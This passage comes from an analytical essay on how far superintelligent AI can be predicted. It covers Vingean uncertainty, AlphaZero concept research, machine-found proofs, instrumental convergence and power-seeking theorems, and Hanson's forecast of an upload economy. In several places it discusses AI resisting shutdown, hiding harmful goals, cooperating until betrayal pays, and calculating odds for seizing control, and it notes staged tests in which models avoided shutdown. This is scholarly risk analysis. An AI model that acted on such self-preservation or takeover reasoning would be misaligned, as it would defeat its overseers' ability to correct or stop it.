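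The Brier score, where lower is better, can measure how predictable the result is. If we ignore draws, the stronger player's expected score is the probability p that they win, and a forecaster who always states p will get an average Brier score of p(1 − p).

| Rating gap | Probability that the stronger player wins | Forecaster's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
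| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

So as the gap widens, the result becomes easier to forecast, even though the weaker player finds the moves harder to guess. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term for being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take while being fairly sure what they will achieve. Deep Blue's programmers were in this state. They had given up the ability to predict its moves, which would have let them play as well as it did, but they knew it would steer the game towards winning positions. The article explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

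Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the difference between what an observer believes before and after an event. As a rule of thumb, he takes surprise to be proportional to the gap in intelligence. In chess this can be true of the moves but not of the result. If an observer gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, learning which one the machine played carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of surprise. If a player rated 800 points above its opponent has a 99% chance of winning, learning that it won carries log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits.

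Someone can know how a process will end without knowing any of its steps. Arbital explains this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about the next move from either machine, but very different expectations about who will win. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely because it looked poor, the observer should conclude that the move is probably better than it looked and that the human opponent is in more trouble than it appeared, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

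The observer, then, has probabilities for Deep Blue's moves and also knows that Deep Blue selects them for a purpose. An ideal reasoner who could calculate every line of play to the end would not need to know the second fact, but nobody can do that for chess.

Arbital notes an exception for domains that are very simple and closed. A child who has learned the best play in noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent, because no strategy can beat it.

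### Why the goal has to be known

The figure of 0.99 applies only if both players are trying to win. If there is a 10% chance that the stronger player has taken a bribe to lose, the probability that they win drops to about 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89. Widening the gap to 2,000 points would raise it only to 0.90. When an agent is much more capable than its opposition, nearly all the uncertainty about the outcome is uncertainty about what the agent wants.

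According to LessWrong's reply to the central argument, if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we do not know how. When the goals are unknown, extra ability makes the outcome harder to predict. A weak agent with strange aims mostly fails and leaves the world roughly as it was, but a very capable one may succeed, so a forecaster has to consider every aim it might have. Whether people could know a superintelligence's goals beforehand depends largely on how its makers choose them and how reliably they can instil them.

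Knowing the goal is also less informative outside chess. In chess, only the result counts, so it doesn't matter whether checkmate comes from a rook or a bishop. But someone who knows that a superintelligence will try to make energy as cheap as possible can predict cheap energy without being able to predict, from this alone, who will own the power stations or what will have happened to the land around them. Yampolskiy makes a related point, that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. The more a goal leaves out, the less it helps with forecasting, and many of the things people want to know about the future would be side effects of someone else's plans.

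Elo ratings also come from past games. An observer who gives Deep Blue a 99% chance of winning relies on its record as well as its purpose, but the first superintelligence will have no record at superhuman tasks. People might infer its ability from tests or its design, though they could get this wrong too.

In his replies to the 1998 commentators, Vinge came close to describing Vingean uncertainty himself. He recalled suggesting that, after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal they could state and whose success they could objectively measure. He thought Nielsen had found some good counterexamples, since physics and mathematics rule out certain clear goals. Even so, the suggestion is a forecast of what superhuman minds would achieve, but not of how they would do it.

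### Goldfish, chimpanzees and insects

Vinge learned about the problem as a young writer. He had sold a story, "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and tried to write a sequel about the first human to receive the same treatment. In a passage that Arbital quotes, he recalls how the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell's objection was about the character's specific actions and thoughts, which a storyteller has to supply.

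Vinge later made a broader claim, comparing humans facing posthumans to chimpanzees or goldfish facing humans. On this view, people would be unable to guess a superhuman mind's next step and would also have no idea what it was doing, just as a goldfish has no idea that its bowl is in a dentist's waiting room.

Vinge also wrote in his 1993 essay that people could no more use a machine of the kind Good described as their tool than rabbits or robins can use people. That comparison is about control, and a rabbit that can't control a farmer might still be able to predict when the farmer will appear.

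Hanson replied in 1998 that the comparison puts all creatures on a single ladder of intelligence and assumes that none can understand those much higher up. He thought theories of language, logic and computation suggest instead a sharp line between very restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans crossed this line when they acquired general language. In Hanson's view, goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, rather than because we are so far above them. A creature that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general should be able to understand much about a mind more capable than its own.

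He added that a society can handle more complexity than any of its members can. In the emails by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan gave the examples of the Boeing 747 and Excel, which companies build even though, he had heard, no single person fully understands either. Sullivan took this as a sign that a kind of superhuman intelligence already exists in the form of firms and markets.

As Vinge summarised Hanson's argument, a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in some general way, "though perhaps slowly". A general mind has no fixed limit on what it can eventually work through, but the slowness may matter a lot because people living with a superintelligence need answers in time to use them. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, but at one step per second they would need about 32 years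 to follow what a machine running a billion steps per second does in one second. At the end they may have no idea what the computation was for.

History poses a further problem for Hanson. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital entry on "cognitive uncontainability", which means that people cannot think of all the strategies an agent might use. As the entry notes, people in the tenth century could not anticipate the twentieth, although both centuries' people were the same species. Tenth-century people had language and abstract thought, so they had already crossed Hanson's threshold, but they did not foresee antibiotics or radio. Crossing the threshold helps people understand a new idea once someone explains it, which is different from foreseeing it. The example does not support the goldfish comparison either, because a bright tenth-century scholar with a good teacher and enough years could presumably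 have learned how a radio works, which a goldfish cannot do.

In defending prediction, Finney accepted that insects may have no understanding at all and may be little more than natural robots. He asked only whether their built-in models predict humans well enough for their own purposes. His examples of butterflies and cockroaches showed that they often do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that prediction requires comprehension. But lice, fleas and cockroaches did well around humans, and an argument based on them leaves out every species that humans destroyed, whose models of us were presumably not good enough.

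The insects' models also come from natural selection over many generations of contact with humans or other large animals. People have had no contact with superintelligences, but they can reason about a kind of mind before they meet one, and here Hanson's point supports Finney's. A cockroach species adapts to a new poison only as the survivors breed, whereas people can think about the poison beforehand.

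During the debate, Vinge himself described a superhuman mind that would be easier for people to imagine. Self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind. A superhuman might likewise have a conscious self not much deeper than a person's, on top of an enormous unconscious system, so that it would seem like a human with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Such a creature would be easier to sympathise with but not much easier to predict, because its decisions would depend on the unconscious system, which nobody, perhaps including the creature, could inspect.

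The 1998 discussion did not settle the question. In its last days, Mitchell Porter joked that he had listed the possibilities, flipped a coin, and so discovered the truth that a superintelligence "really would be fundamentally incomprehensible to human beings".

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Machines now surpass people at some tasks, so evidence can replace part of this argument. Three abilities are distinct: predicting what a superior mind will do, understanding afterwards why what it did works, and verifying that it works, whether or not one understands why.

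DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas inside it that human players did not have, and then to teach them to people. They searched the program's internal numbers for patterns that corresponded to its preference for one line of play over another. They called each pattern a concept, and did not decide in advance which concepts to look for.

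The researchers then kept a concept only if they could teach it to another network through example positions and it seemed new to human chess. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* reports that the teaching test removed 97.6% of the concepts and the novelty test a further 27.1%. If the second figure is a share of the concepts that remained, fewer than 2% passed both tests.

Four grandmasters then took part. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is a former world champion, and Gukesh won the title in 2024. The study had three phases:

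- **Baseline.** The players tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept.
- **Teaching.** They saw what AlphaZero would have played in those positions.
- **Test.** They tried new positions that illustrated the same concept.

After a little teaching, the players did better in the last phase than in the first. The right answer to each puzzle was AlphaZero's own choice, so they had become better at predicting a superhuman player's moves. This agrees with Yampolskiy's concession about better-than-random prediction and counts against the goldfish comparison, at least in chess.

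The study tested only four players, and because the researchers compared each player with their own earlier performance, some of the gain may have come from practice. The four are also among the best players in the world, so the study does not show that an ordinary player could learn the same things. The most important limit is that the players saw only the few concepts that had already passed a teaching test, so their success does not show that people could learn most of AlphaZero's concepts. People might still be able to learn the discarded concepts through a better method than teaching by example.

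Other research suggests that part of a chess machine's knowledge is close to ours. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although nothing in its training rewarded it for thinking like a person. Many of these concepts became recoverable around the point in training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. Apparently some human ideas about chess are good enough that any strong player is likely to arrive at them.

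Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found less overlap. They studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no concept that is present in half of the positions. The result suggests that people can't assume a machine that starts from recognisable ideas also finishes with them. It does not prove that the deeper layers contain ideas people could never learn, since a network may store a familiar idea in a form that this kind of test misses.

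### Proofs that people can check

The central argument is strongest in mathematics, because anyone who could predict a proof line by line would already have the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. People had not found the new procedure themselves, but they could check it by working through the algebra.

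By 2026 language models were producing proofs of new theorems. For one set of results in number theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro generated the initial proof of the first theorem in an autonomous run, and another was proved in a similar run. People contributed more to the second theorem, supplying a key construction, a descending chain of divisors, and suggesting two of the supporting lemmas. The mathematicians then wrote and reviewed the final proofs, using the machine's versions as starting points where suitable. So in this case people could verify the machine's work and understand it well enough to rewrite it.

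People can sometimes verify a proof without this understanding. OpenAI's programming tool Codex also translated a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If Lean accepted a proof with millions of steps that no human could follow, the proof would still be trustworthy. People would only have to trust the small program that does the checking and make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. The second task can be difficult, since a slightly wrong definition may turn a hard theorem into a trivial one.

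A checker of this kind also removes the need to know a machine's goals, on which predictions under Vingean uncertainty depend. An observer must know that Deep Blue is trying to win to predict that it will, but can predict that any proof Lean accepts will be sound without knowing the goals of the machine that wrote it. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive mathematicians could withhold proofs or choose misleading theorems to work on, but it could not get a false theorem past a checker that is free of errors.

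A less intelligent mind can check a more intelligent one's proof because everything that determines whether the proof is correct is in the proof itself. But it cannot tell whether a superintelligence's plan for an economy will leave people better off in thirty years by inspecting each step, because the answer depends on how the world responds. To check the plan, it would have to forecast the plan's consequences.

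## What could be known in advance about any superintelligence?

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, the writer Damien Broderick suggested that perhaps no lesson of human history would guide people after the middle of the 21st century, except "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics". Bostrom, in his comment, added the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence. Later writers added that some means, such as money and staying alive, are useful for almost any end. We can use all of these to predict something about a mind that nobody has built yet, but they differ a lot in how much they help with what most people want to know, such as whether humans will survive and who will be in control.

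### Limits from physics and computation

Nielsen's counterexamples to Vinge are the most secure predictions anyone has made about superintelligence. Special relativity rules out faster-than-light signals because anyone who could send them could also send messages into the past. Suppose a signal travels at speed u and takes time t to arrive. For an observer moving in the same direction at speed v, the time between sending and arrival is

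t′ = γt(1 − uv/c²),

where c is the speed of light and γ is a positive number. If the signal travels at twice the speed of light, t′ is negative for any observer moving faster than half the speed of light. That observer sees the signal arrive before it leaves, and a reply by the same means could reach the sender before the original message went out. Nobody has found evidence that this ever happens, so Nielsen thought faster-than-light signalling was very likely impossible.

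He also cited the impossibility of quantum cloning, which means copying a quantum state without knowing what it is. Suppose a machine turns state A into two copies, AA, and state B into BB. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the machine receives a weighted combination aA + bB, it must produce aAA + bBB. But two real copies of the combination would be

(aA + bB)(aA + bB) = a²AA + abAB + abBA + b²BB,

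which matches the machine's output only if a or b is zero. Two groups of researchers noticed this in 1982, although physicists had known the relevant facts since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can discover new limits on future technology without discovering any new physics.

This limit does affect secrecy. In quantum cryptography, an eavesdropper can't copy the particles that carry a key without disturbing them, no matter how intelligent it is. A superintelligent eavesdropper could still attack the equipment or trick the people who use it.

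Nielsen's example of a problem that provably has no efficient solution was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of a huge logic circuit from a short description of it. If the work doubles each time a problem grows by one unit, a computer a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger, because 2²⁰ is about a million. But such proofs concern the hardest cases, and in practice a good approximation or a solution to the easier cases is often enough. Nielsen also noted that computer scientists had settled very few of the important questions in this area. For example, they did not know whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

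Yampolskiy quotes two more arguments of this type from Arbital. The first is that we understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. This rules out only the chemical method, since nuclear reactions can turn lead into gold. The second starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if the universe has so many places for them to arise. Faster-than-light travel would make the puzzle worse, because aliens could then have reached us from much further away. Seeing no sign of them is therefore weak evidence that even the most capable minds can't travel that fast.

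Most of these physical limits are too remote to constrain how a superintelligence would deal with people. Light can circle the Earth about seven times a second, so its speed would hardly limit a superintelligence confined to this planet. Nielsen conceded that the constraints he had listed were arguably not very interesting. A superintelligence could make everyone rich or kill everyone without breaking any known law of physics.

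### The builders' values

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom tried to predict much more than this. He reasoned that if a superintelligence's makers could influence its values, its advanced technology would let it make the world conform to those values.

Bostrom called his forecast the "track hypothesis". The first step is to list the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when someone creates the first superintelligence. For each value, some state of the world contains as much of it as possible. He called that state an attractor. He expected history to enter one of a small number of tracks and follow it to the attractor at the end. He also expected the superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, rearranging matter into whatever structures best realised the chosen value.

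The track hypothesis, if true, is very informative about things that matter to people, since human survival would depend on whether the winning value required it. But Bostrom acknowledged that someone could know the value and still be unable to work out the attractor. For example, nobody today can say what a universe with as much pleasure as possible would look like. Some values also leave the outcome open. If the builders mainly wanted people to run their own lives, a forecaster who knew this would still have to predict what people would choose.

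The forecaster also has to be right about who will build the superintelligence, what those people will want, whether they will manage to instil those goals in it, and whether a rival will interfere. Someone who is 80% confident of each judgement, given that the earlier ones are right, should be only about 41% (0.8⁴) confident of all four.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers can give it a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it began as an upload, it may inherit the motives of the person it copies, and may keep some of them even after enhancement makes it superintelligent. Bostrom urged caution about this inference, because uploading or later changes could corrupt those motives. Even if we know almost nothing about a system's goals, we may be able to predict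 some of the means it will use.

The paper also defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (a goal an agent has for its own sake). For example, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. If the thesis is right, we can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence, and have to look at how people made it.

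Bostrom seems to have become less confident in the designers of a superintelligence. In 1998 he wrote that it would have its designers' values unless they made a serious mistake. By 2012 he thought it was probably technically easier to build one whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi than one that valued human welfare.

### Can developers set or read a system's goals?

The route through design works only if developers can give a system the goal they intend, or at least find out which goal it has. They can't yet do either reliably. The philosopher David Thorstad reviews some well-known failures in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The reward itself was wrong. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned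 to pursue the keys for their own sake. It did well in training, and the extra goal showed only when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, where it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from these failures, because the programs were very simple. Language models learn from text about nearly every area of human knowledge and understand instructions much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

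This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with the power to carry out such a plan, because a system can describe a value correctly without being guided by it. To learn whether a value guides a system, developers would need to read the system's goals directly. Thorstad accepts that even current systems remain difficult to interpret, citing a 2025 review of open problems by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. Thorstad also accepts that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

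A small error in a system's goals might not matter much. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It would be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those people want it to have, but a forecast based on its designers' intentions would be nearly right. The forecast would fail badly only if the system cared far too little about some human interest, or so much about something else that it would sacrifice that interest. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that errors will grow this large. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney says it is still unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies from AI agents will be hard.

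At present, the builders' values can be used to forecast only what will happen if the builders succeed, and the evidence doesn't support a precise probability of success. Inheritance is a more promising basis for predicting what uploads will do, because people already know a lot about human motives. Language models are an intermediate case, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and developers then reward the behaviour they want, but nobody copies a particular person's motives into them.

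### Means that serve almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. If it is true, forecasters can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. For instance, they would try to improve themselves and to make their goals more precise. The published version of the paper (Omohundro 2008) begins with a robot that plays chess. He claims that unless its makers take special precautions, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without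 regard for anyone else's safety. It would resist being turned off even if it didn't value its own survival, as long as it worked out that it would then win no more games.

Bostrom gave five examples of such means, and was careful to say when each would stop being useful.

| Means | Why it serves many goals | When an agent might not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its goal | A copy would do the work just as well |
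| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | Adopting a new goal would persuade others to trust it |
| Thinking better | It makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | It gets more of what it wants from the same inputs | Development costs more than the technology is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | Rivals already own them, or they cost too much to acquire |

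Even an agent with a modest goal might want a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that it counted correctly, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will keep checking if using more resources has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

Bostrom thinks this way of predicting works better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to recognise what would help them. He doesn't think it lets us predict their specific actions. This is Vingean uncertainty again, except that we can predict a means the agent will acquire rather than its final goal.

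If he is right, we can use instrumental convergence to foresee some of the things that matter most to people, because humans use resources that a superintelligence might want and could try to switch it off. It also means that past good behaviour is poor evidence about future behaviour. An agent that wants digits of pi may cooperate with people until it expects that destroying them would get it more digits.

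### Counting possible goals

A small example shows why an agent with unknown goals might tend to keep its options open. Suppose it can turn left, where there is only one outcome, or right, where there are three outcomes and it can choose whichever it likes best. Let the values it places on the four outcomes be independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so that there are effectively no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite, and three of the four are on the right. So

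P(the agent prefers to turn right) = 3/4.

If turning left leads to one outcome and turning right leaves n outcomes open, an agent with randomly drawn values will turn right with probability n/(n + 1). For example, if turning left means being shut down and turning right leaves 99 outcomes open, 99% of such agents would avoid being shut down.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results of this kind, which don't require the rewards to be independent draws. They studied agents that move between states of an environment and collect a reward in each. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. The highest is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18, so three quarters of the orders again favour turning right. The theorems extend this method of reordering rewards to more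 complicated environments where the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as how well it could do from its current state, on average, across many possible reward functions. They leave out the reward for the current state and scale the total so that it stays finite when the agent cares about the distant future. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. If it can also move to a second state, and remain in whichever it prefers, its power is 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two random rewards.

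Turner and colleagues also apply their results to the video game Pac-Man. If the agent's goal is to maximize its average reward over unlimited time, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best to avoid immediate death by a ghost, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the real score. From such results, they conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that give enough weight to the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

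The theorems in that paper concern agents that behave optimally in a finite environment, which real systems rarely do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that other researchers have since extended the results to some non-optimal agents and to agents that learn their own goals during training.

### Real goals are not random draws

The 3/4 result assumes that every assignment of values is equally likely, but developers don't choose goals at random. If their training makes an agent prefer the outcome on the left 99% of the time, the agent will turn right only 1% of the time, no matter how many outcomes are on the right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

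Thorstad illustrates the objection with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If the four numbers are shuffled, a crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 orders, which is 3/4 again. Yet nobody would conclude that Thorstad was lucky not to become a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some of these assignments far more likely than others. The number of crimes available had little effect on which values he ended up with. He expects the same of a superintelligence that can learn about morality and has had reasonably good training.

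I think this is right about what the theorems alone can prove, but it shifts the question back to training. Counting possible goals is a reasonable starting point only for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals. Once we know something about that, we should use it, and our confidence then depends on how well training works.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. We could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network that the agent can never leave, made up of harmless states such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine outcomes and the rest of the world has three, the same reasoning implies that 3/4 of agents would choose to go there. If this is a real prediction, we could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If it isn't, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then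 we shouldn't infer much from drawing shutdown as a single state. Nielsen's definition of unpredictability had a similar problem, because it also gave different answers for different lists of outcomes.

Thorstad also objects that a means can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at any cost. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. So he separates three claims: that power is useful for most goals, that most agents would pursue it to some extent, and that most agents would pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems at best support the first two, while the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options,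 because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Tarsney defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. He agrees that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but shows that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more of it. For example, if an agent can have either a large sum of money or an advanced laboratory, we can't predict which it will choose unless we know what it wants. He thinks the idea becomes more predictive if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option would let it bring about any outcome, no other option could serve its goals better.

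Much still depends on the agent's goal, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agent values its best possible outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and cooperating with humans would certainly give it an outcome worth u. If it tries to seize control, it gets its best outcome with probability p and otherwise its worst. It will prefer to try only if p is greater than u. An agent that could get 90% of what it wanted by cooperating would need a better than 90% chance of success, while one that could get only 5% would try with a 6% chance. An agent that strongly objected to seizing control might refuse at any odds, because even a successful attempt would not lead to its best outcome.

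Researchers have also tested language models for this kind of behaviour. In some staged scenarios, models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, but the results vary with the model and the wording of the task. It is hard to tell whether a model did this because staying active served its goal or because it was imitating something in its training data.

### Competition among many agents

Competition might make some behaviour predictable even if nobody knew what the agents wanted. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that if there were several independent, competing agents, we could predict some of their behaviour from economic rationality. In standard economics, when many firms can make the same product and buyers can switch easily, its price falls towards the cost of making it, because a firm that charges much more loses its customers, whatever its owner's motives.

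Selection can have a similar effect over a longer period. Suppose spenders own 99% of all wealth and increase it by 5% a year, while savers own the other 1%, reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year. The savers catch up after

ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 years,

and after another 99 years they own 99% of the total. A forecaster who had no idea what most agents wanted at the beginning could still predict who would be rich at the end. Hanson's economic forecast for uploads relies heavily on competition of this kind. The prediction fails if the spenders tax the savers, or agree on rules that limit growth.

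Economics also gives a reason to expect trade between unequal partners. In his 1998 comment, Sandberg appealed to the law of comparative advantage, by which even a group that is better at everything can gain by specialising and trading with a weaker one. Suppose that in an hour a superintelligence can produce 1,000 designs or 1,000 meals, and a person can produce one design or ten meals. The superintelligence gives up one design for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. Both gain if the person cooks and sells meals to the superintelligence for, say, half a design each.

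The law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the cook will earn enough to live on. If the superintelligence can cheaply run more copies of itself, the price of a meal will fall towards the cost of having a copy cook it, which may be less than the cook needs to survive. The argument also assumes that the superintelligence will buy what it could simply take.

All these predictions fail if there is only one agent. Bostrom calls a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition a singleton. It could waste half its resources forever without losing anything to a competitor, and it might refuse to develop a profitable technology that threatened its own stability. Forecasters would have to predict its behaviour from its goals and the means of achieving them. These means would be easier to predict than those of competing agents. A singleton could benefit from colonising space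 almost regardless of its goals, while a competing agent that started late might find that its rivals had already taken everything within reach.

A forecaster first needs to know whether there will be one agent or many. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several competing agents. Sandberg thought it unlikely that superintelligence would give its first owner unlimited power over everyone else. That would require that no other technology could stop it, not even a simple one such as hiding. The owner would also have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, able to detect attempts, and willing to use its power despite the risk that desperate groups would retaliate. The United States had the first nuclear weapons and still couldn't stop other countries from building them. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb,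 could design its own successor and look for rival projects.

It may be unclear how to count superintelligent agents. In 1998, Yudkowsky asked whether superhuman minds would have conflicting goals or limited resources, or whether there would even be more than one separate agent. Bostrom later noted that advanced software agents might swap memories and skills so freely that they formed a "functional soup" instead of a society of lasting individuals. Competition could also end by agreement. Humans find it hard to make binding promises, but Bostrom argues that agents could enforce deals by changing their own final goals and letting others verify the change. If rivals all adopted the same goal in this way, they might act as a singleton, and a forecast based on their competition would no longer apply.

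## Can a society of uploaded minds be forecast in detail?

Uploads should be easier to predict than a superintelligence with unknown goals because they would start with human motives. Hanson has used this advantage more than anyone. His magazine article *If Uploads Come First* (1994) outlined a society of uploads, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded the outline to cover details such as the cooling pipes, working hours and voting rules of upload cities.

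He also finds most of the future hard to foresee. In the 1994 article he wrote that nobody can say with much confidence how space travel, for example, will affect ordinary people, because so many other changes may come first. Uploading seemed to him an exception, "like a sight on the horizon much clearer than the terrain inbetween", because copying minds would have sharp consequences whatever else had happened by then.

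The forecast gets past only part of Vinge's wall, because fast uploads would be only weakly superhuman. In Bostrom's terms, Hanson forecast verticality without superintelligence. He expected the upload era to end once human-level AI became cheap or engineers could substantially redesign brains, and he found it "particularly hard to project beyond this point".

### One changed premise

To make an upload, engineers would scan a brain, record its cells and their connections, and run a model of them on a computer. They would need to know how each small part responds to signals, but not how the parts together produce thought. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can do this without understanding the program. Engineers might therefore copy a mind before they could design one.

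In the book, Hanson assumes that this has happened, changes as little else as possible, and works out the consequences with standard results from other fields. He starts with physics and electrical engineering, moves on to economics and business, and ends with sociology and psychology, where he relies more on data and less on theory. When he needs a number, he picks the value that is most likely or simplest to analyse. In the *Introduction* and opening chapters, he calls the result a baseline from which to project variations, and his conclusions "educated and often weak guesses".

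Four assumptions carry most of the weight:

- Within about a century, engineers can make uploads cheaply, copy them, and run them at different speeds.
- Brains remain so poorly understood that engineers can make only limited adjustments, or "tweaks", to an upload.
- Other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human-level abilities when uploads arrive.
- Markets are competitive, and no worldwide authority controls who makes copies.

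Human psychology would tell us little about uploads if engineers could redesign them freely, and if other AI were already as capable, nobody would need to hire uploads.

### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson's main argument starts with one upload, a contract lawyer who is neutral about having more people like herself around. Someone offers to lend her the price of a new brain and body for a copy, which would work as a lawyer and repay the loan. She might well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. In symbols, the condition is

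w ≥ h + r + m,

where w is the copy's yearly wage, h is the cost of running it, r is its loan repayments, and m is whatever else it needs to find life worthwhile.

Suppose the right-hand side is $15,000 and lawyers earn $120,000. She keeps agreeing to be copied, and wages fall as the number of lawyers rises. If the wage halves every time that number quadruples, it reaches $15,000 after three halvings, when there are 4³ = 64 times as many lawyers. By then many of the original lawyers have left the profession, and a large share of practising lawyers are copies of her.

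The forecast holds even if only a few uploads feel as she does, provided they cannot conspire to keep wages up. So a forecaster only has to know that a few people among billions would accept the deal, which is much easier to be sure of than what an average person would do.

Other professions follow, because lenders will also pay for copies to learn any trade where wages are still high. Hanson estimates that by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. He notes that most humans lived near subsistence before the industrial era.

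Low wages also determine who multiplies. The uploads who keep making copies are capable people who value life even when it is hard, and investors speed this up by looking for such people to lend to. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human. He compares their members to Olympic medallists and heads of state. Uploads who copied themselves just for pleasure would become numerous for a while, but would lose out in the long run because their copies earned a poor return. Selection would also favour people who think ending a short-lived copy is no worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

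### Speed, growth and the working day

Raising and training a person takes about two decades, but a factory could build an upload's hardware and immediately load a trained worker onto it. The economy could then grow about as fast as factories can duplicate themselves, which Hanson estimates would mean doubling every month or so.

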